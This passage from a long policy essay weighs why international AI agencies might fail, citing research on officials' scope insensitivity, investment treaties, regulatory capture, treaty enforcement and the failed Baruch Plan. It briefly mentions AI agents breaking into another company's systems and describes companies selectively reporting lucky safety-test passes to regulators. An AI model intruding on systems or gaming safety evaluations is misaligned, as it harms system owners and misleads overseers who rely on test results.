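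The officials' valuations rose much more slowly than the programmes' impact. Toma and Bell measured an elasticity of 0.33, meaning that a 1% increase in impact raised an official's valuation by only about 0.33%. At that rate, an official would value a programme that does twice as much good about 26% more. A sample of the American public was somewhat less sensitive to scale, with an elasticity of 0.21, or about 16% more for twice the good. Experience in evaluating programmes made no apparent difference, according to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*.

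Two simple aids raised the officials' elasticity by 0.20, enough for a doubling of impact to add about 44% to the valuation. One showed programmes side by side, and the other combined their features into a single measure of impact. Toma and Bell think part of the problem is the difficulty of comparing several kinds of impact in one's head, which is a cognitive limit more than a lack of concern. But only 13% of those invited took part, and they judged ordinary programmes rather than a small chance of an unprecedented disaster.

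The political scientist Joshua Kertzer made a much wider comparison in the *American Journal of Political Science* (2022). He collected experiments that researchers had run on both political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, and ordinary people. In 88% of the 162 comparisons, the treatment's effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. Kertzer also found that the two groups' views on foreign policy were much more alike once he adjusted for demographic differences. In the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), he attributes many of the gaps in attitudes to "basic compositional differences" rather than expertise.

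Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, give defenders of the designers' limits argument a reason to be cautious about applying every finding about the public to diplomats. Kertzer's main result survived many of their checks. But when they removed placebos and other unsuitable cases, only 28 of the remaining 139 treatments had clearly affected the public, and only 30 had clearly affected elites. If researchers post a leaflet to voters and senators and nobody reads it, the two groups will respond identically whether or not they think alike.

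Among the 30 treatments that affected elites, 63% had a significantly different effect on the public. That figure probably exaggerates the gap, because some treatments will have seemed to affect elites only by chance. It still makes Kertzer's 88% look much less decisive. But before any treatment, the two groups' opinions and decisions were very similar in Guntermann and Lenz's own analysis, with a correlation of about 0.87.

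Officials are also about as willing as the public to entrench their own party's power. The political scientist Curtis Bram found this in five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and ordinary Americans. The tendency was strongest among committed ideologues, politicians in close races and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening.

Officials can, however, correct their mistakes when somebody can run an experiment. Briscese and List ran a large field experiment showing that a widely used policy did not work. Policymakers had been too optimistic about it, and they changed their view when they saw the evidence. Officials can't correct mistakes about a global catastrophe this way, because nobody can run the experiment.

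### Treaties whose risks went unnoticed

The best evidence about people who negotiate treaties comes from investment law. In an investment treaty, states promise to protect one another's investors. Modern treaties let private arbitrators review a wide range of government acts and decide whether the government must compensate a foreign investor. Developing countries signed many of these treaties and later faced large bills.

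In *Bounded Rationality and Economic Diplomacy*, Poulsen studied why developing countries had signed investment treaties. Bounded rationality means making decisions with limited information and attention, often by using shortcuts. He drew on archives, statistics and interviews with many negotiators, according to IISD's *An interview with Lauge Poulsen, author of Bounded Rationality and Economic Diplomacy* (2016). He concluded that governments in these countries had typically overestimated the treaties' economic benefits and practically ignored their risks. They also had poor advice. One reviewer of the book noted that World Bank officials, UN officials and Western lawyers had promoted the treaties.

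Poulsen and Aisbett (2013), in *When the claim hits*, found that developing countries often ignored the risks of investment treaties until an investor brought a claim against them. They compare this to how individuals behave in experiments and field studies. This delay in learning is the most worrying part for AI, because a government can survive an expensive arbitration and negotiate more carefully next time, but it may not get a second chance after an AI catastrophe.

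Investment treaties are the closest match in the research to the designers' limits argument, because the people who wrote and signed them had the bias themselves. But the bias led them to give arbitrators more power than they would have wanted, because they overlooked a remote danger in the treaty itself. In negotiations over AI, the remote danger is the one the treaty would prevent, so overlooking it would lead officials to give inspectors too little power. A minister who has learned from investment law to fear hidden costs in treaties might be even more reluctant to give inspectors power.

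### Sixteen people close to policy

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people in and around government about the obstacles they saw to managing catastrophic risk. The interviews took place between late 2019 and 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes each. Some interviewees were civil servants working for the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others came from civil society or private companies. All worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology, though not all dealt directly with catastrophic risk. Nathan and Hyams sorted the answers into four themes: scepticism, realism, influence, and governance outside of government.

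The scepticism was about existing arrangements. A UN health-security official said in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Several people believed that a disaster would have to happen before anything changed. In late 2019, months before Covid-19 arrived, a senior government adviser recalled that the United States had rethought homeland security only after the September 11 attacks, and feared that the world would treat pandemics the same way.

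Under realism, interviewees described the pressures on governments and officials. They said a government that produces something everyone needs in an emergency will serve its own citizens first, because they will punish it if it doesn't. International civil servants are under pressure from the mandates their member states give them, the daily news and rival agencies. Interviewees also pointed to causes other than power. One compared legislators to single parents with three jobs, who have no time to think beyond the next task. Several distrusted grand new systems designed from the top down, which in their experience soon got lost in turf battles.

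Most interviewees still thought that one person could do some good, a theme labelled influence. One had helped a congressional staffer change some minor wording in a directive, which led to significant funding for ethics research. The staffer's boss, he said, "doesn't really actually care or understand these issues". Another found that talk of global catastrophe scared senior leaders, and recommended the duller phrase "tail end risk mitigation". Many also put their hopes in scientists, companies, investors and funders outside government.

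Nathan and Hyams then sorted the obstacles by level. They put economic and strategic competition between states at the top, followed by obstacles within institutions, which were short-term incentives, neglect of the subject, unhelpful policy language and the momentum of existing policies. They recorded no new obstacles at the level of individuals. On its face, this counts against the argument about designers' limits, at least as an account of moral cognition, since the people closest to the problem blamed institutions and geopolitics.

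The interviewees' own stories complicate that result. A member of Congress who neither cares about a risk nor understands it has both a motivational and a cognitive limit. The UN official's remark that people naturally focus on whatever is in front of them arguably describes a limit of individuals too. People are also bad at noticing their own biases. An official who values a programme only 26% more when it does twice as much good doesn't experience this as a bias, so he is unlikely to mention it to an interviewer. Interviews can show which obstacles officials notice, but they may miss others.

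The small sample is another limit. A random sample of 16 would have about a 3% chance of missing a view held by one official in five, and a 44% chance of missing a view held by one in twenty. This sample was also not random, since Nathan and Hyams started with trusted contacts, who led them to others. They say they cannot generalise to all policymakers. The interviews are also old by the standards of AI. Officials in 2019 had not yet seen AI agents break into another company's systems, which the UN panel had described by 2026.

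### The view from the laboratory

Experts advise negotiators and sometimes write the rules themselves, so their habits of thought matter too. Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 researchers for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, about half in AI and half in biotechnology. Most worked in the United States and the rest in the European Union.

The most striking finding was an "engineering mindset", a strong preference for understanding and building things over thinking about how to govern them. One senior AI researcher found policy "boring and distressing". Another computer scientist said that colleagues building advanced AI knew somebody would have to create institutions to control it, but thought of that as someone else's job. These people understand the technology better than almost anyone, but this mindset makes them less motivated to work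 on governance. It comes from curiosity and has little to do with whether they care about strangers.

Many interviewees described themselves as exceptions among indifferent colleagues. Either they were unusual, which is fairly likely among people who agree to an interview about catastrophe, or scientists care more than they admit to one another. It is not possible to tell which from the interviews. Researchers also often had strong opinions about the dangers of a neighbouring field, where they had no influence, but gave less thought to the dangers of their own.

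The researchers explained their profession's behaviour mainly by incentives, especially money. One described people with technical skills leaving Washington for better-paid work in California. Self-regulation had some success in biotechnology, where companies that make DNA to order had formed a consortium to deal with dangerous requests. But membership was voluntary and covered only about 80% of orders, so a buyer with bad intentions needed to find only one company outside the consortium.

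### Who saw the progress coming?

Designers also have to judge how fast AI will change, and recent forecasts have been poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

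Some of the misses were large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem that famous by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% that September.

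Most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Some people expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, *AI 2027*, a figure they later revised to about 75%. These tests are also not fully independent, because a single faster trend in AI can raise the scores on all of them at once.

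Todd blames his errors partly on not knowing whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He also misread the test scores by treating small gains as minor. On the curve that such tests tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A perfectly altruistic official could make the same mistakes, and a committee would not average them out, since nearly everyone erred in the same direction. The likely result is a rule that covers the AI its drafters expected but takes effect after more capable AI has arrived.

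Company leaders' forecasts came closest, though these leaders also had the most to gain from telling investors that progress would be fast. Over these 18 months, a drafting committee that discounted their forecasts for that reason would have done worse than one that accepted them and added a year. But the leaders would also have views on how strict the rules should be, and the committee has no similar record for checking those views.

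## What do the incentives of states, officials and companies do to international agencies?

A drafting committee that foresaw AI progress perfectly could still create a weak agency. Member states would control its funding, its staff would have careers to protect, and it would depend on AI companies for much of its information. The agency could fail even if everyone involved understood the danger and cared about preventing it.

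### How states keep control

In economics, a principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone else to do a job the way you want it done. A patient (the principal) goes to a doctor (the agent) because the doctor knows more about medicine, but that also makes it hard for the patient to tell whether an operation was necessary or merely profitable. In an international agency, the member states are the principals and the secretariat is their agent. States might delegate inspections, for example, because a country will admit neutral inspectors more readily than a rival's. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) describes delegation as a trade-off in which states gain efficiency and legitimacy but lose some control.

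States keep ways of restraining an international agency, and the simplest is money. Suppose one state pays 25% of an agency's budget, and salaries take up 80%. If that state stops paying, the agency will have to dismiss staff even if it cuts all its other spending. A director who knows this will think hard before accusing that state of cheating. States also choose the director, so a director who wants a second term needs their support. A former senior UN figure interviewed by Nathan and Hyams complained of the "tenaciousness of member states" in using their control of mandates and resources.

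Some states can also block decisions. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which set the main rules of world trade before 1995, a panel judged disputes between members, but either side could veto its report. A country that had broken the rules could therefore block the ruling against it (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*).

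A state can leave an agency as a last resort. Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, find that some withdrawals hasten an organisation's end, while the departure of a dominant regional power can prompt reform. So giving in to a powerful member's threat to leave is not always safest.

Governments have legitimate reasons to want these controls. Inspectors could leak a company's secrets or favour a rival, and few states would join an agency they couldn't restrain. But the members with the most influence over an AI agency's budget would probably also have the most advanced AI.

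The political scientist Terry Moe argued that American agencies are deliberately designed so that they cannot work, because rival factions bargain over the design and the result is a dysfunctional compromise. Gray doubts that this applies to international organisations, because no state has to create one and governments would be unlikely to pay for offices and staff if they expected the organisation to fail. That is probably true of most trade organisations. After a frightening AI incident, though, governments might want to be seen to act, and creating a weak agency would be an easy way to do so.

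### How officials acquire aims of their own

Barnett and Finnemore's *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) argues that principal-agent theory does not explain why an international agency's aims would differ from those of the states that create it and write its mission. A doctor, by contrast, has interests before any particular patient arrives. An old answer, that officials want bigger budgets and more territory, does not fit NATO in the 1990s, when many of its officials opposed an expansion that should have given them both.

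Barnett and Finnemore's own answer starts with the German sociologist Max Weber's argument that officials have power because people accept impersonal rules as legitimate and because officials know things that politicians don't. Staff at the UN's refugee agency, for instance, help decide who counts as a refugee, and thousands of lives depend on their decisions. But the rules and expertise that give officials this power can lead them to undermine their own mission.

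An agency can come to treat a procedure as its purpose. UN officials came to see elections as the sign of a successful peace operation, and held some that they knew were premature. In Bosnia, the elections confirmed the results of the ethnic cleansing that outside powers had intervened to prevent. An AI agency whose inspectors were good at counting chips might similarly keep counting them after developers had learned to build dangerous models with far fewer.

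Officials also apply general rules where they don't fit. During the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) prescribed budget cuts and high interest rates, much as it had in Latin America. But the Asian governments had not been overspending, and the IMF later admitted it had made matters worse.

Small exceptions to a rule can gradually become normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Barnett and Finnemore suggest that something similar happened at the refugee agency, which once insisted that refugees return home only voluntarily and safely, but slowly relaxed both conditions. Each exception can look harmless, but the effects add up. If each one cuts the remaining safety margin by 5%, only about 36% of the original margin is left after twenty. The officials who grant the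 last exception may never have known the original standard.

People with the same training may also stop noticing what outsiders see. The anthropologist James Ferguson compared a World Bank report on Lesotho with the country itself and found that the report described a place with exactly the problems the bank knew how to solve. In other organisations, departments disagree about what the mission is. UN staff in Bosnia had orders to protect civilians and a strong tradition of not taking sides, and their policies contradicted one another.

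These cases show that such failures occur, but not how often. Barnett and Finnemore chose them as illustrations, and knew of no study of how exceptions become normal inside an international organisation. They also say that bureaucratic culture makes such failures more likely but not inevitable. If they are right, though, some of an agency's worst faults may develop after it is set up, rather than being inherited from the people who designed it.

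### How companies come to guide their regulator

A regulator is captured when it serves those it is meant to regulate. This can happen without bribes or threats, even when everyone is honest, because the regulated companies have the knowledge the regulator needs.

An AI company has the model, its training records and the engineers who know what went wrong during training. An agency has to ask for all this, and the company has some choice about what to measure and report. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing any given safety test by luck, a company that runs twenty such tests has an 88% chance of getting at least one pass, which it can truthfully report. The UN's scientific panel depended partly on company disclosures when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

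The agency also needs people who can understand the answers. Many will have trained at the same companies, and some will hope to go back for better pay. They may sincerely think a rule is impractical because everyone they respect thinks so. Some of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees thought that politicians defer too much to people with technical knowledge in science policy generally. One who had worked in both government and a large company said decision-makers in each relied on technical assessments when they were uncertain.

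Tobacco control offers one remedy. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. Participants in the research for *Complex Interventions for a Complex System?* proposed similar clauses in new treaties on other unhealthy products. The idea fits AI less well. Doctors can show that smoking kills without help from cigarette companies, but outsiders can say very little about an unreleased model, so an AI agency could not limit its contact with companies in the same way. It could still require them to hand over information while denying them a vote on the rules, and pay its own experts well enough that they stay.

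### Why a good compliance record can mislead

By the 1990s, researchers had found that states mostly comply with their treaties, even when nobody punishes violations. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes concluded that most violations come from vague treaty wording, a lack of administrative capacity or changes beyond a government's control. On this view, a violator usually needs help or a discussion more than a penalty. If this is right, an AI agency might also work without penalties.

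Downs and colleagues think this mistakes easy rules for good behaviour. They imagine a school board member who compares orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both make few mistakes, so she decides rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music. States also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break.

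The depth of an agreement is therefore what matters, meaning how far it makes its parties depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements are usually harder to keep. In a hypothetical case, two countries agree to limit frontier AI training, and both benefit as long as both comply. If one secretly cheats for a year, it gains an advantage over the other, which then abandons the agreement as punishment. The more the honest country has held back, the further ahead the cheat can get, so the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the agreement as the agreement deepens.

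| Yearly benefit of the agreement to each country | Extra gain from one year of cheating | Years without the agreement needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | 1 |
| $20 billion | $40 billion | 2 |
| $40 billion | $160 billion | 4 |
| $80 billion | $640 billion | 8 |

The table assumes that inspectors catch every cheat. If they catch only half, the punishment has to be twice as large. The table also counts a loss in eight years as equal to a loss next year, which few governments do. If a government values each year's benefits at 95% of the previous year's, losing the agreement forever is as bad as losing 19 years of benefits now. If it values them at 80%, the permanent loss is equivalent to four years of benefits, and threatening to end the agreement can't deter cheating on the deepest one in the table. Impatient leaders can therefore sustain only shallow agreements,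 even if they sincerely intend to comply when they sign.

Downs and colleagues find the same pattern in a model of trade in which both countries begin with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

Their historical evidence is less clear-cut. The first major arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union were shallow. The 1972 agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers at about the level both sides already planned, and the next one would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. In trade, by contrast, rules and penalties became stricter together. Members of the GATT, the trade system in place until 1995, used sanctions only once. Its replacement, the World Trade Organization (WTO), authorises retaliation against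 a violator unless every member objects.

The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was unusually ambitious, and its parties broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit for converted ships, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about. Vague drafting can explain some of the violations, but not why shipbuilders understated the size of their ships.

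Downs and colleagues have more trouble explaining the nuclear treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s, which made deep cuts with little provision for punishment. They reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the country's earlier plans are a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. That may be right about the later agreements, but the Soviet Union still existed in 1987, when it agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. A change in what leaders want can evidently make deep cooperation possible without much enforcement, though people drafting an AI treaty can't count on such a change.

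### Which treaties work?

A 2022 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined whether treaties achieve their intended effects. According to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail for the team to combine them statistically.

Poirier and Hoffman, two of the researchers, summarise the results for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. They report that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and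 transparency were not associated with better results.

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them. Treaties also seemed to have less effect when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because each country had to be satisfied.

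This is the best broad evidence for putting penalties into an AI treaty, but it has the same selection problem as the compliance record. States choose which treaties to make and which to enforce. They may accept penalties only when they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. Or they may insist on penalties when they most expect cheating, which would make it look less effective. Statistics on existing treaties can't easily separate these possibilities.

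Trade may also be a special case. Customs records show what crosses a border, and a country hurt by a new tariff can impose one in return. Other countries have no such obvious reply when a government tortures its own citizens. AI falls between these cases. A government could respond to a violation by restarting a training run it had halted, but that would bring back the danger the treaty was meant to reduce.

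A finding of "no measurable effect" is especially weak evidence about whether a treaty against catastrophes works. Suppose a treaty halves the yearly chance of a nuclear war from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of fifty years without one would be about 61% without the treaty and 78% with it. After fifty years without a nuclear war, we could hardly tell whether the treaty had worked, even though halving the risk would be an enormous achievement.

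### Agencies that carry on regardless

Some international organisations stop achieving much but keep holding meetings. Gray studied 70 organisations that promoted free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. Gray counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it met and its members traded at least as much as their size, distance and other ties would predict, and as a zombie if it stayed active but its members traded less. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

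International organisations seem more likely to die over longer periods. *Death of international organizations* found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 had ceased to exist. An organisation can also recover by changing what it does. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little in trade for fifteen years, then turned to security and built what many consider the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa.

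Gray argues that good staff, and the freedom to use them, keep organisations alive. The Caribbean Community put its headquarters in Georgetown to acknowledge the part Guyana's prime minister had played in founding it. Guyana was then fairly prosperous by the standards of its neighbours, but as it became poorer and the city more dangerous, the organisation had trouble filling senior posts. To test the idea more widely, Gray compared cities by the extra pay the US State Department gives its employees for working in unpleasant or dangerous places. Organisations in cities with higher hardship pay were more likely to be zombies, and those with more independent secretariats were more likely to be alive.

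Neither result proves causation. Poverty and violence near a headquarters may hold back trade directly, and states may give more freedom to a secretariat that is already doing well. The trade measure may also overstate the organisation's effect, because members might have traded just as much without it. Still, the results suggest that states can damage an agency by controlling it too tightly. But designers who give officials independence to protect them from governments also make it harder for governments to correct the habits that Barnett and Finnemore describe.

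An AI agency that kept publishing inspection reports after its methods had stopped working could be worse than no agency, because governments might believe they were safe and cancel other precautions. Failure is easier to see when a trade organisation stalls, because merchants notice that the tariffs are still there.

### Can an agency change what states want to do?

The political scientist John Mearsheimer would have expected most of these failures. He argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mainly reflect the distribution of power among states and have little independent influence on them. States fear being cheated, and they also fear that a rival will gain more than they do, because the rival might turn the difference into military strength. That second fear alone can make an agreement fail, even one that would make both sides richer.

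In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) reached a similar conclusion about AI. He called a global regulatory authority "unwise and unlikely to work", because many countries would never give up AI capabilities that their adversaries were developing. He recommended constant communication and informal rules instead.

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied to Mearsheimer that institutions can change which actions serve a state's interests. They accepted that states are self-interested and that power matters, but argued that states often fail to cooperate because they don't know what others are doing or can't make credible promises. An institution can supply that information and make reciprocity easier, so that each state cooperates as long as the others do. Information about how the gains are divided can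 also ease a state's fear that a rival is gaining more.

Suppose two countries each score 10 points if both hold back on AI and 4 if both race. If only one races, it scores 8 and the other scores 0. A country that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of holding back expects 5 points from holding back and 6 from racing, so it races. If inspections raise its confidence to 80%, it expects 8 points from holding back and 7.2 from racing, so it holds back, even though neither country has been punished or become kinder.

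Now suppose that racing alone is worth 12 points instead of 8. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does, and information won't stop it unless it also expects to lose something later. Inspectors can still help by detecting violations, but only if someone then acts. That may be why Poirier and Hoffman found little benefit from transparency on its own. This need for a later penalty also limits what reciprocity can do for AI. If a year of cheating could give a country a lasting lead, it might no longer need anyone's cooperation by the time the punishment began.

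Keohane and Martin are more persuasive in general, because the WTO's members change their behaviour when they expect lawful retaliation. Mearsheimer's doubts are most convincing where a single violation could be decisive. Whether AI is such a case depends partly on whether governments care more about getting ahead of their rivals or about avoiding a disaster that would hurt them all.

### With better designers

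If everyone who designed an AI agency understood the danger and cared about all of humanity equally, they would not write loopholes for their own countries' companies. They could picture the harm, so they would not accept a tiny budget. They would probably also agree to penalties that ordinary negotiators reject.

They could not choose their successors, however. If two countries each change leaders four times, and each new leader has a 15% chance of being willing to cheat, there is a 73% chance that at least one of the eight will be. Both governments would know this, so even if both were honest, they would have reason to distrust a promise with no inspections or penalties behind it. Someone would also have to impose the penalties, which would often hurt their own country too.

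If every future leader and executive were as well meaning as the agency's designers, most deliberate cheating would end. But the agency's officials could still come to value a procedure above its purpose, and its headquarters could end up in a city where few experts want to live. Companies would still know more about their models than the inspectors did, and an engineer who honestly believed that a dangerous model was safe could persuade the inspectors of it.

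Better designers would therefore help, but many of the hardest problems would remain. The designers' limits argument is right to include incentives alongside moral cognition, but it focuses too much on the designers, because many of the incentives that weaken an agency act on the people who govern, staff or supply it years after it is designed.

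## How did the designers of nuclear control end up with the IAEA?

Governments tried several times between 1945 and 1970 to bring nuclear technology under international control. The first detailed plan would have given one world body ownership of every dangerous nuclear plant. Governments ended up instead with the IAEA, which inspects plants that belong to others. The period is a good test of the argument about designers' limits, because the surviving memoranda and speeches often show whether ignorance, indifference, distrust or national advantage stopped people from choosing something stronger.

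### A plan to own every dangerous plant

In 1944, a year before the first atomic bomb test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to open talks with the Soviet Union on international control. Bohr left the meeting thinking he had made an impression, but Roosevelt mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada made the first public proposal for nuclear safeguards in November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, according to *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007).

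The UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, and a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to work out what the United States should propose to it. David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company, chaired the group. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three business executives. In about seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which most people call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

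The consultants started by trying to design an inspection system and concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. Their main difficulty was that making nuclear fuel and making a bomb are largely the same process. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can explode, so 140 kilograms of natural uranium contain about one kilogram of it. Enriching the uranium to 4%, enough for a typical modern power station, means removing about 115 kilograms of the rest. Going on to 90%, enough for a bomb, means removing only 24 more, so anyone who can make the fuel has already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb.

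Inspectors would therefore have to judge what a plant's owners meant to do with it. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists and probably students. Talented people would not want such dreary police work. Inspectors also could not search intelligently for a factory if they had never heard of the principle it worked on. And as long as rival countries ran plants they could use for weapons, each would suspect the others and so have a reason to cheat.

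The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants, leaving safer work to countries and companies. This would make inspection much easier, because anyone else running a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also do research, which would attract good scientists and keep it ahead of cheats. It would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would have a large head start if the system collapsed.

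The plan was technically flawed because it relied partly on "denaturing", or mixing nuclear fuel with material meant to make it useless for bombs and hard to purify. Other scientists soon objected, and the method never worked as its supporters had hoped.

The consultants understood the danger and accepted that their plan would end the American lead. They had started far apart but agreed within a month, which suggests that close study can change how people think about an unfamiliar risk. But all five were Americans advising one government, and they left open when the United States would stop making bombs, the question that mattered most to Moscow.

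### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the American plan at the UN, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of their plan. His version left mining to private companies where possible and added punishment for violators. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and said that no country should be able to veto it.

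The veto lets any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council block its decisions. Baruch argued against it because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, leaving no time for debate. But the veto mattered less than he thought. Critics including Acheson pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the real sanction would be war, which other countries could wage whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch had also told the American public so often how important the veto was that he left himself little room to compromise.

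The order of the steps was a more serious problem. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, but the United States would stop making bombs only once the whole system worked. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

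Baruch saw the danger. He opened by telling delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead". He more likely made his changes for the reasons Zaidi and Dafoe give: vanity, a wish to protect American industry, and a wish to limit the damage if the Soviet Union cheated.

### The Soviet reply

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require countries to destroy theirs within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Like the American plan, the Soviet plan put the early risks on the other side, because the United States would have had to disarm before it could know whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb.

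The Soviet position on inspection shifted. In July, Gromyko said that the Americans greatly exaggerated its importance, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. In October, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation warned Moscow that it seemed to oppose any checking. Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies a few weeks later, as documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show. The documents do not show that he wanted a deal. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given the bomb up.

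At the end of December the Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none for Baruch's plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, so the plan had effectively failed.

In 1947 the Soviet Union made another proposal. Bertrand Goldschmidt, then an adviser to the French delegation, thought it very similar to the treaty that most countries accepted two decades later. In an article for the IAEA (1986), he argued that such a treaty, had every country joined, could probably have slowed or even prevented the arms race. He also noted that the United States then had so few bombs that it could not have hidden many. If inspectors had overlooked one bomb in ten, they would have missed two or three of the roughly two dozen that existed in mid-1948, but more than a thousand of the 10,000 or more that existed by 1959. An early agreement would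 have been far easier to check, though it is doubtful that Stalin would have kept it.

### Why the negotiations failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. One was that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to bomb every Soviet nuclear plant. The Americans were worried about their security too. Their army was going home while Soviet troops stayed in Europe, so they would not give up the bomb without strict controls, according to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy.

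Even clear-sighted and well-meaning negotiators would have faced the same problems. Few people understood the bomb better than Oppenheimer or had done more for international control, yet by mid-1947 he was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks because he had concluded that nobody could negotiate with the Soviet Union.

The same history also offers plenty of evidence of cognitive limits. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four. Two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but Groves controlled the secret information and could tell his critics that they didn't know the facts. In January 1946, American war planners assumed they had 196 bombs when there were about seven. A joke in wartime Washington held that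 the Russians couldn't deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. Officials who thought this way expected a long monopoly and saw little reason to make concessions for an agreement. Stalin, meanwhile, does not seem to have feared the bomb's effects or an arms race.

Fear may also have narrowed what people were willing to consider, as Buchanan and Powell's theory of moral concern would predict. Support for international control fell sharply in February 1946, when Americans learned of a Soviet spy ring. But the fear was largely justified, because there were spies and Stalin was building a bomb. The contempt was the clearer mistake, and it made American officials too relaxed.

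Zaidi and Dafoe list five changes that might have made control possible. Four concern power and conflicting interests: a Soviet Union content with second place, fewer disputes in Europe and Asia, equal military strength, or an America that stopped the Soviet programme by force. The fifth is policymakers with far more foresight or far more fear of an arms race. This leaves room for the argument that the designers' limits mattered, but they think policymakers would have had to change their thinking radically, and that better-informed policymaking alone would probably not have been enough. Their evidence comes mostly from the American side, where historians have more material.

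Incentives therefore seem to explain this case better than moral cognition does. Bad judgement led officials in Washington to undervalue an agreement, but better judgement there would not have changed Stalin's mind.

### Atoms for Peace and the 1957 Statute

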